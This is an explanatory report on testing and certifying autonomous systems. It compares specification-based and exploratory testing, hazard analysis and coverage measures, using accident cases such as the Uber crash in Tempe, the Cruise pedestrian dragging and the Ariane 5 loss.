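# Exploratory and specification-based testing of autonomous systems, and the limits of certification

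## The two ways of testing and what certification asks for

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in surroundings its designers do not control. Examples include driverless cars, drones, sidewalk delivery robots and the computers that steer aircraft away from one another. Before such a machine is used around people, its makers test it, and an outside authority often decides whether the results are good enough. In specification-based testing, engineers check the machine against a written list of requirements, with the expected result of each test fixed in advance. In exploratory testing, they use what the machine does in one test to choose the next, hoping to find problems that nobody wrote down. Authorities mostly ask for tests set in advance. How they should judge exploratory results is less settled, and this matters most for autonomous systems because requirements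 leave out so much of what can go wrong on a street or in the air.

### The system, its specification and its tests

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. The paper treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A system with "high autonomy" performs all its planned functions under certain circumstances, such as within a certain area, and its operator may safely leave it alone. A delivery robot that works in one neighbourhood by day would be an example. Engineers call the circumstances in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain, which can cover roads, weather, speeds or airspace. A narrow domain makes autonomy easier to achieve, since a robot that stays indoors when it snows doesn't have to be able to travel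 through snow.

Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) read 45 papers and interviewed practitioners for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, and found no universal definition of an autonomous system. Some interviewees held that a truly autonomous system must change its own behaviour as it gains experience. Others also included machines that follow fixed rules. This report uses the term broadly, to cover both.

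Many of these systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. One example is the software that picks out pedestrians in a robot's camera image. Because a trained network has no hand-written rules that an engineer can read to see what it will do, Song and colleagues conclude that reviewing the code and testing each small piece in isolation are inadequate. If the system continues to learn after release, it may later respond differently to the same input, which makes tests hard to repeat.

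A specification states in writing what the system must and must not do, and under what conditions. Engineers often write it as "shall" sentences, such as "the robot shall stop before it touches a person who steps into its path." Testing this requirement takes a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour counts as a failure. A contact sensor would be enough for this requirement. For "the robot shall not get in people's way", the oracle may have to be a person watching from the sidewalk, and two observers may disagree.

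Coverage is the share of a defined set of requirements, code paths or situations that the tests have exercised, so full coverage can still miss failures that depend on something outside that set. *The Nature of Exploratory Testing* (Kaner, 2006) gives an example from the 1980s, when office phones sold by the company Telenova kept crashing at busy times at a stockbroker's office. Testers had already run every line and branch of the code. The fault was in how a phone recorded its calls on hold. A phone could hold ten calls, but the programmers had left room for twenty records to be safe, and the software cleared the records whenever it detected that there should be none. On a busy enough day, stray records could build up to twenty-one before they were cleared, which crashed the phone. Nobody saw the crash in the laboratory because nobody there could put more than ten calls on hold. The failure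 depended on a long sequence of events, and the testers had measured coverage of code, not of sequences.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a finished product meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what people need, which also tests whether the specification was right. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's engineering handbook, describes verification as providing evidence that the product met every "shall" statement, and validation as checking that it works as customers and users expect in the place where they will use it. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the two in 1984 as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

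A collision with a delivery robot shows how the two ways of testing can give different answers. On 12 September 2025, in West Hollywood, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. The robot then braked, and the scooter ran into it. According to the company's statement in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot had stopped fully when it sensed a pedestrian nearby, "which is considered its fail-safe state."

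Suppose the specification required the robot to stop when it sensed a pedestrian at close range. A test team walks someone up to the robot, and it stops every time, so it passes verification. On the sidewalk, the robot also stopped in front of a man on a scooter who was accelerating to get around it. A person on foot can usually sidestep a robot that stops, but a scooter at speed can't do so as easily. The robot therefore fails validation, because stopping was the wrong requirement for that situation. This is a specification gap, where the stated requirements don't capture what people want from the system.

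The rest of the incident was more ordinary. Serve also said that its software for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had instead caused the robot to get in the way. The requirement to yield was sound, but the robot did the opposite, so testing that requirement with a moving scooter might well have caught the fault.

Starship's delivery robots in Pittsburgh were a purer example in 2019. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reported that the robots apparently waited in the curb ramp for a chance to cross the street. The University of Pittsburgh paused its trial after a student in a wheelchair said one had trapped her. Most people would want a robot to wait off the roadway, but a robot that waits in the ramp blocks the only part of the curb that a wheelchair can climb. NASA advises talking to customers and other interested parties early and often to avoid such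 surprises. It is hard to know whom to talk to about a sidewalk robot, since most of the people it meets never ordered anything.

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, think that in many so-called failures of autonomous systems, the machine functions properly but follows a different notion of success from the one its users hold. Often the mismatch appears only once untrained people use the machine.

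### Who chooses the next test

The designer of a specification-based test writes it before anyone switches the robot on. For the stopping requirement, this means specifying the robot's speed, the distance at which a dummy will step out, and the result that counts as a pass. Another team can then repeat the test and compare results. A pass means that the robot met the requirement in that situation. If it passes in enough situations, the team can begin to make claims about the requirement as a whole, though even then the tests don't show that the requirement was worth having.

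An exploratory tester might begin with the same robot and the same dummy. The robot stops correctly. The tester then makes the dummy stop too and move off to the left, and the robot edges left as well. Next, the tester might check whether the robot does this again, and whether it does it with something on wheels. Each trial depends on the last, and the tester may begin with only a rough idea of what the robot should do, recognising bad behaviour on seeing it. If the tester finds no failures, we can conclude little, because the result depends on the tester's skill and the length of the search. A failure is much more informative because it is a definite event that other people can try to reproduce once the tester has recorded the conditions.

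Cem Kaner, the software tester who coined the term "exploratory testing", criticizes testing from a fixed script because a list of what to look at also determines which faults the tester will miss. He compares it to factory inspection, where checking every copy for the same things makes sense because the design is fixed and the same few defects turn up at a known rate. A software fault is in every copy, and repeating a test that has already passed mostly looks for the same fault again. His point about finding new faults is fair, but he undervalues repeating tests after a change. NASA lists this as a way to make sure that a repair has not broken something that used to work, and the makers of autonomous systems change their software all the time.

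The two kinds of testing can overlap. Kaner holds that a tester can work from a specification in an exploratory way, by taking a requirement and looking for conditions under which it fails. Exploratory testing can also be automated. After the hold-queue fault, Telenova built a simulator that fed long chains of random events to its hundred phones, and the team could adjust the mix to include more holds or more conference calls. Programmers added checks to the code, which wrote alerts to a log. After each run they reproduced and fixed what they could, and when few alerts remained they moved on to the next group of features. Kaner calls this a classic example of exploratory testing.

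Bach (2015), in *History of Definitions of ET*, traces the first known appearance in print of the term "exploratory testing" to Kaner's 1988 book *Testing Computer Software*, some of which Kaner says he wrote in 1983. Its early meanings were loose and included "quick tests" and "whatever comes to mind". In Satisfice's *Exploratory Testing*, James Bach, a testing consultant who did much to spread the idea, explains that Kaner was inspired by John Tukey's phrase "exploratory data analysis". Bach had noticed that testers without a script found more bugs than testers with one. He saw this in practice, not in a controlled experiment, but it led him to investigate why. His best-known definition of exploratory testing, from 2003, is simultaneous learning, test design and test execution. By 2015 he had dropped the term from his own method because he thought all testing was exploratory to some degree.

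### What a certifier accepts

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an accredited body, that a system meets a standard or regulation. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal rather than scientific assessment. An independent body checks for conformity, so a certificate is only as informative as the rules behind it. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty.

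A certifier can look at evidence about how the developer built the system and evidence about how the system behaves. The first kind includes records of who reviewed the requirements, how engineers traced each one to a piece of the design and to a test, and how the company handles hazard reports. The second comes from simulations, test tracks and real operation. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. Tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a robot will meet, and a careful process gives some reason to trust the robot in the rest. But a careful process can still produce a robot that parks in curb ramps, and only observing the robot will reveal that. The new UN rules for driverless cars, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), call for both kinds of evidence.

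A developer may bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single bright-line measure of performance. For a delivery robot, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the sidewalks of one city in daylight. Narrower claims would support it (that the robot stops for people, leaves ramps clear and stays out of the road), each with its own evidence and a reason why that evidence is enough. A reviewer can challenge any step in the argument, but cannot see from it whether the developer overlooked a claim.

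Certifiers have good reasons to demand criteria fixed in advance and results that someone else can repeat. A company that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can choose ones it has already met, and companies that face different tests cannot expect equal treatment. Bach, though enthusiastic about exploration, grants that formality allows testers to make strong statements about what they have and have not shown. Exploratory testers object to fixing criteria early because, as Kaner observes, the earlier people design a test, the less they understand the product and its risks. Bakirtzis and colleagues add that nobody can fully specify the open world in which autonomous systems work, and they want regulators to revise a system's permitted uses as they learn more from testing.

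The US Food and Drug Administration offers a partial solution in a neighbouring field, the software that companies use in making medical devices. Under its non-binding guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), exploratory tests can count as evidence if the tester first sets objectives with a pass/fail criterion for each, and afterwards records the testing, the problems found and how the company dealt with them. The tester chooses the steps in between. In the agency's example, a tester exploring a spreadsheet types text into a field meant for numbers and gets an error. The company adds a rule that the field accepts only numbers, and tests again.

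The guidance does not cover autonomous systems, and a spreadsheet is very different from a robot on a crowded sidewalk. But the example suggests that the conflict is narrower than it first appears. The certifier does not need to be able to repeat a search that finds a failure, as long as the failure can be turned into a requirement with its own repeatable test. A search that finds nothing is harder to handle. A developer would like to offer it as evidence of safety, but a certifier has no obvious way to tell whether the system is sound or the tester did not think of the right tests.

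A developer seeking approval for an autonomous system works in roughly this order. Engineers write the specification, look for gaps in it, derive tests from it and judge their coverage. They calculate how much accident-free operation would demonstrate the safety they claim. Testers search for failures that no requirement covers. The developer moves the system from the laboratory into public use in stages and applies for approval, a process that differs between a learned component in an aircraft and a driverless car. After approval, the developer and the authority monitor the system in service and decide when to restrict it. Engineers may have to return to the specification after an unexpected result at any step.

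## Writing the specification and finding what it leaves out

Engineers usually write a safety specification in three steps. They decide where and when the system may operate, list the dangerous states it could get into there, and turn each one into a requirement. Anything they miss in an early step will also be missing from the later ones. For example, if nobody thinks of wheelchair users when listing the people on a sidewalk, the requirements will omit them, and so will the tests based on those requirements.

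### Operating conditions, hazards and requirements

The specification starts with the operational design domain. A report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes the domain for the self-driving cars Uber was testing there. Uber let the cars drive themselves at up to 45 mph on city and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, in most weather but not heavy rain or snow. They could do so only on routes Uber had already mapped. The software enforced the map limit by preventing anyone from switching on the self-driving system elsewhere. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to enforce the weather limit.

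Limiting the conditions in which a system may operate creates further requirements. Hollander (2025), an engineer whose company sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, notes in *Spec bugs* that the makers of a car not meant to drive in snow must still test what it does when snow begins to fall.

The next step is to identify the hazards. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions outside the system. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. Separating hazards from losses helps engineers focus on what they can control. The designers of a nuclear plant can't choose the wind direction, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

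Engineers write a requirement by stating the opposite of a hazard. "Aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum separation". They also write a second requirement for when the first is violated, which says that if two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding.

In older methods of finding hazards, an analyst takes each part, such as a pump, valve or sensor, asks how it could fail, and traces the consequences. This suits machines whose accidents begin with something breaking, but Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which nothing broke. In one, a rental company in Washington State had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took these cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

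### A hazard analysis of an aircraft's brakes

Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such cases. Its users study a system's commands as well as its parts, asking who or what gives each command, on what information, and when the command would do harm. The handbook's main example is the autobrake, a computer that applies an aircraft's wheel brakes after landing.

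The analysts begin by naming the losses, in this case death, injury and damage to the aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft doesn't slow down enough on landing. Another is that it slows down late in a takeoff, when it is already going too fast to stop safely on the runway.

The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. The flight crew arm the autobrake and can override it, and the autobrake commands the brakes. Sensors feed back wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. The analysts also list the information each controller needs to act. For the autobrake, this includes whether the aircraft has landed.

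In the third step they take each command and go through four ways in which it can do harm.

| How the command can do harm | Example for the autobrake | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The computer doesn't give it | No braking after landing, though the crew armed the autobrake | Must brake after landing when armed |
| The computer gives it | Braking during a normal takeoff | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
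| It comes at the wrong time | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Must start within a set number of seconds |
| It lasts for the wrong time | Braking stops while the aircraft is still going fast | Must continue down to a set speed |

Each entry includes a context, because braking is dangerous only in some circumstances. The handbook leaves the number of seconds and the speed blank, so engineers still have to work them out from the aircraft.

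Finally, the analysts look for reasons why the computer might give a harmful command or withhold a necessary one, such as a loss of power or wrong information. The handbook describes a real landing on a very wet runway, where the wheels skimmed over the water. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the software kept them locked until it detected wheel spin and weight on the wheels. It did not detect these signs, so the reversers stayed locked and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. An autobrake that relied on the same signs could fail in the same way. Checking each part for breakage would not reveal this problem, but an analyst who notices it can add a requirement that the autobrake must recognise a landing on a flooded runway.

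The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way, and Thomas (2024) teaches a simplified version of the case. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors signaled a touchdown, and the computer shut off the engines in mid-air. According to the handbook, such false signals were normal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention them.

STPA still depends on people's imagination to name the losses and supply the contexts. The four kinds of harmful command may be provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas claim, but no proof covers the examples in the middle column. An analyst who doesn't know that runways flood won't list a flooded runway as a context. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for the last step, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

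Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, doubt that manual analysis can overcome the assumptions of the people doing it. They imagine a courier robot that swerves off the road to avoid a pile-up, having calculated how to stop on the grass. The grass is covered in snow, which the designers never considered, so the robot slides towards a crowd of children.

### The robot in the curb ramp

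A delivery robot in Pittsburgh trapped a wheelchair user while it was standing still. Hollander uses the case as his example of a specification gap, or "spec bug", and guesses that nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. This is easy to miss because engineers tend to treat stopping as the remedy for other hazards, as Serve Robotics did with its robot's fail-safe state.

The usual way of listing losses makes this kind of omission more likely. Leveson and Thomas suggest that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. A passer-by in a wheelchair is neither a manager nor a customer, so she depends on a regulator or a thoughtful engineer to consider her safety. "Injury to people" would be on almost any list and covers her in principle, but someone still has to notice that a robot blocking the ramp leaves her in the road with the traffic.

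Hollander advises generalising from a gap once it is found. If a stationary robot can be dangerous, so can a stationary car, for example one that stays parked as a tsunami approaches. He doesn't think anyone can list all such cases in advance, even though each looks obvious afterwards.

### Uber's assumptions about people

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened in those seconds.

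| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and standing still by turns | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
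| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record it couldn't calculate that she was moving, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually does. It could have predicted that a steadily tracked pedestrian would cross, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

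Within the limits that Uber had set on braking, a car at that speed needs a little over 40 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction even at 2.6 seconds would therefore have left enough time to stop for her.

Uber's design also assumed that the operator in the driver's seat was watching the road. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the car would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Uber rarely checked the cameras that could have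 revealed this habit. According to Fortune (2019), the company had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors and varying how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

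### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

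Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car that stays in traffic may cause a second crash. Developers call the aim a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum. He suspects that public criticism also influenced the design, since stranded Cruise cars had repeatedly blocked San Francisco's streets.

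The engineering consultancy Exponent worked out why the taxi moved, and Cruise (2024) filed its analysis with a California regulator. The software was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over after a less severe one, such as a side impact. It distinguished between them by where it had last tracked the object it hit. Just before impact, the laser sensors used for this tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for another place to stop. It abandoned the manoeuvre only when her body made the wheels slip. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

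Exponent identified no hardware or software fault behind the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", where a part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. In hindsight, it is easy to state the missing requirement that after hitting what may be a person, the car must not move until somebody knows where that person is. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the precautions that could have prevented the dragging entirely. The wait might have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over.

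Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that the defect might make the car pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". According to NHTSA's recall notice, moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

### Ariane 5 and software from another rocket

A specification that is right for one machine can also be wrong for its successor. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to navigation software reused from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below that limit, so the engineers, who were short of computing capacity,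 left the conversion unprotected against larger values.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number that depended on that speed overflowed. The routine that calculated the number was of no use after lift-off. The overflow shut down the navigation computer, as it had the identical backup a moment earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The navigation unit's requirements left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so reviewing the unit against them could not have shown the mismatch.

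Hollander calls this a "reuse bug" and concludes that developers must fully verify each new version and each new operational design domain. That is expensive, but a smaller check relies, as the one on Ariane 5 did, on somebody deciding correctly in advance which old assumptions still hold.

### Behaviour that training leaves open

When a written requirement leaves something out, a programmer has to choose what to do, and a colleague can later read that choice in the code. In a learned component, the outcome may depend on chance. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained fifty copies of an image-recognition network on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated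 versions of the pictures. The researchers found a similar effect in networks that detect eye disease, which differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Neither the training data nor the test specified how a network should treat a pixelated picture, and each copy treated such pictures differently. A developer who retrains a car's pedestrian detector may therefore get one that scores the same as before but responds differently to a person in the rain.

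Hollander argues that specification gaps grow when developers train a car end to end, so that learned software does nearly everything from reading the sensors to steering. Developers who build a car from separate parts have to specify at least what each part passes to the next. Those who train end to end can start with almost no specification, and Hollander sums up the initial one as "Imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer". They then add scenarios and checks, which gradually become the specification. Testing also becomes harder because there are almost no separate parts to test. Developers may have the network output an account of what it is doing, but Hollander considers such accounts suspect.

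Hollander founded Foretellix, which sells tools for this sort of testing, and he concludes that testing is almost all a developer needs. His point about testing a system without separate parts is sound, and it agrees with what Song and colleagues concluded about learned components. He gives examples to support his claim that the gaps themselves grow, but no count comparing the two kinds of system, and the Tempe crash is evidence against that claim. Uber's software had explicit rules about where pedestrians go, which left out crossing mid-block. A network trained on recordings of human drivers would have had many examples of people crossing that way, without anyone having to write it down. End-to-end training probably closes some gaps left when an event is so common that nobody thinks to mention it. It is less likely to help with a person trapped under the car, which good human drivers almost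 never encounter.

Learned behaviour can also depart from an existing rule. Koopman notes that California's traffic code tells drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. The Cruise taxi sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did clear the lane, but the Nissan then hit her and knocked her back into it, and the taxi's extra speed left less time to react.

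Hollander claims that developers can often correct such habits by repeatedly and automatically penalising bad shortcuts in training, so that the system learns what they wanted. The results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest caution, because penalties shape behaviour in the situations that developers try, and copies of a system that behave alike in those situations may still differ in others.

### Whether better hazard analysis would have helped

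A safety engineer might reply that most of these gaps come from poor preparation, and that a proper hazard analysis would have found them. This is persuasive in Cruise's case. According to Koopman, some of the company's staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". But an analyst using STPA would have started with the command "pull over after a collision" and asked when it could do harm. One ordinary answer is "when a person is under the car", which the analyst could have reached without imagining a woman thrown off another car.

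In Tempe, Uber already knew that pedestrians might jaywalk. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, some operators told investigators that they occasionally met one, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber used this knowledge in its training course but not in its software design, so a longer list of hazards would have made little difference. The NTSB faults Uber for managing an anticipated risk badly. STPA might have helped more with the operator, because it treats a person as a controller who needs information. An analyst drawing the diagram could have noticed that the car delayed its own braking without alerting the operator, who was supposed to brake.

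The analysis of the robot in Pittsburgh depends heavily on who does it. STPA leads an analyst to ask when the command "wait" could be harmful, a question engineers might otherwise skip. A team of people who walk might list only driveways and fire exits, while somebody who uses a wheelchair would probably mention curb ramps within minutes.

Comparing the old software's assumptions with Ariane 5's new trajectory would have revealed the problem, and the inquiry found that a ground test using simulated flight data could have revealed it too. Analysis helps least with learned components. Analysts can write the requirement that a car must brake for a person crossing anywhere, but they can't determine by analysis which of fifty trained copies will do so at night in the rain.

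Analysts can easily find the right context when they already know about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report some comparisons that avoid this problem, in which analysts did not know that the system they were studying had already had an accident. Only STPA found the cause. This is the right kind of test, but their handbook gives no details of the trials, and they are leading advocates of STPA.

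Even a complete list would leave hard choices, because a remedy for one hazard can create another. Uber delayed braking to prevent needless emergency stops, and Cruise's cars pulled over to avoid standing in traffic. STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how often each case will occur, which a team would need to know to weigh one hazard against the other.

Alexander and colleagues want to supplement manual analysis with automated testing. Engineers would list the elements of a situation, such as terrain, weather and other road users, and a computer would combine them into tests. Since nobody writes these tests one by one, they are less likely to repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions. They would still leave out anything the engineers forgot to list, such as snow.

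## Deriving tests from the specification and judging their coverage

An engineer turns a requirement into tests by picking situations in which it applies and writing down in advance what should happen in each. Because a team can't test every situation, it also needs a way to judge whether it has tested enough. The usual measure is coverage, and how useful a coverage figure is depends on what the team decided to count.

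### From one braking requirement to a set of tests

For example, the US rule *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires a car to brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h. In the official tests, the car must also avoid touching the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle is stationary, the tests run from 10 to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing and from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too. The rule is for cars with human drivers, but engineers would derive tests for a driverless car in the same way.

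Engineers divide the speeds into ranges in which the car should behave in the same way, then concentrate on the edges, where programmers often slip (by writing "less than" for "less than or equal to", for instance). For a stationary vehicle ahead, the tests might be these:

| Speed | Driver brakes? | Expected result | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 km/h | No | Stops without contact | Just above the lower limit |
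| 45 km/h | No | Stops without contact | Middle of the range |
| 80 km/h | No | Stops without contact | Top of the range without the driver's help |
| 81 km/h | No | Brakes, but may hit the vehicle | Just past that range |
| 100 km/h | Yes | Stops without contact | Top of the range with the driver's help |
| 144 km/h | No | Brakes, but may hit the vehicle | Just below the upper limit |

Testing boundary values can also expose faults in the requirement itself. Automatic emergency braking needs to work only above 10 km/h, but the tests start at 10 km/h. The test speed may also be off by 1.6 km/h, so a 10 km/h test could take place at 8.4 km/h. A car that didn't brake at that speed would satisfy the clause on operating speed but violate the one on testing. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026), NHTSA proposed clarifying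 the speed tolerances and moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031.

An expected result means little unless the test conditions are also fixed. The track must be dry, with no rain or fog, and the car may not drive towards a low sun. At 80 km/h, the approach to a stationary vehicle begins 111 metres, or five seconds, away. In another test, the car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches in roadworks, because without that test a car that braked for everything would pass.

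### The case for testing against a specification

Another laboratory can repeat tests derived from a specification, so a carmaker and a regulator who disagree can settle the matter on a track. An auditor can check which requirements have a test and what the result was. After a software update, the maker can run the whole set again, and if a test that passed before the update now fails, the update is the likely cause. Common tests also show where a whole industry falls short. NHTSA reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

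For some software, passing the tests can amount to a proof. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) explains how this works for the controller of a driverless freight train. The controller receives the train's position and speed, how far the train is allowed to travel, and whether there is an obstacle on the track. It tells the engine to accelerate, coast or brake.

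Position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the controller treats most of them alike. When the power is off, for example, no other input matters. Eder and colleagues sort all possible inputs into 28 classes and reduce the controller's memory of the past to six states. Each test uses at most two inputs to reach one of these states, a third from one of the 28 classes, and one more to check which state the controller has moved to. This produces about 600 tests of at most four steps each. In one, the train stands still without permission to move, and the controller should do nothing. The train then receives permission to travel 10,000 metres, and the controller should make it accelerate.

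Any controller that behaves differently from the model will fail at least one of these tests, provided that it has no more than six states and divides its inputs where the model does. Engineers can check both assumptions by analysing the source code. Hidden states can push a system over the limit. The Telenova phone that crashed on its twenty-first stray record had a hidden state for each record that built up. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of extra states that engineers can't rule out.

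The proof also depends on the kind of fault the engineers assume. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) confirms that the method used for the train catches every fault when the number of states has a known limit, but gives an example where it fails for another class of faulty machines. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that three other standard methods can miss faults in some kinds of system unless testers adapt the methods.

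Even a sound proof covers only a small part of the train. The controller receives a single yes or no about obstacles, so the proof doesn't extend to the sensor or learned component that decides whether something on the track is an obstacle. The proof also can't show that the model it is based on is correct.

Engineers also cannot join the short tests together to make a realistic journey. In one of these tests, the train is far from its destination, then suddenly almost there, then far away again, and the test ends while the train is still accelerating. Eder and colleagues therefore propose separate tests of the whole train along real routes, and expect that experts will always have to help design them.

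### Counting requirements and lines of code

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, point out that requirements coverage and code coverage can both miss the same situation. Suppose a driverless car has to overtake an unusually wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions this and no code deals with it, tests can cover every requirement and all the code without including it.

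The weakest measure of code coverage requires only that each line run at least once. Branch coverage requires tests to exercise both outcomes of each decision in the program. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter and requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical programs.

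Under a simplified rule, the train brakes if there is an obstacle, or if its position is uncertain and it is going too fast. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Obstacle? | Unsure of position? | Too fast? | Should it brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the right answer changes each time. If the programmer had typed "or" where the rule has "and", the train would brake in the second row and fail the test. Tests that achieve branch coverage could miss this mistake, because two are enough, such as the first row and a case where none of the three conditions holds.

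Alexander and colleagues nevertheless call the rationale for trusting MC/DC in safety-critical work "extremely flimsy". Other researchers have planted small faults in programs and found that tests that satisfied MC/DC missed some of them. Alexander and colleagues defend the measure only as one part of a broader safety effort.

Code coverage reveals very little about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, in the same order for every image, so one photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of it. The network's ability to distinguish a pedestrian from a litter bin depends on its learned weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

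Researchers have therefore tried counting how many of the network's artificial neurons become active during testing. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), preliminary experiments found no significant correlation between such measures and a network's performance or its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. A high score may only mean that the test pictures have the same biases as the training pictures. If neither set contains a wheelchair, the tests could activate every neuron without showing how the network responds to wheelchairs.

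NLC, a more recent measure, was meant to improve on earlier ones. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that it isn't a coverage measure, because its value has no upper limit and so no value represents full coverage.

### Counting situations

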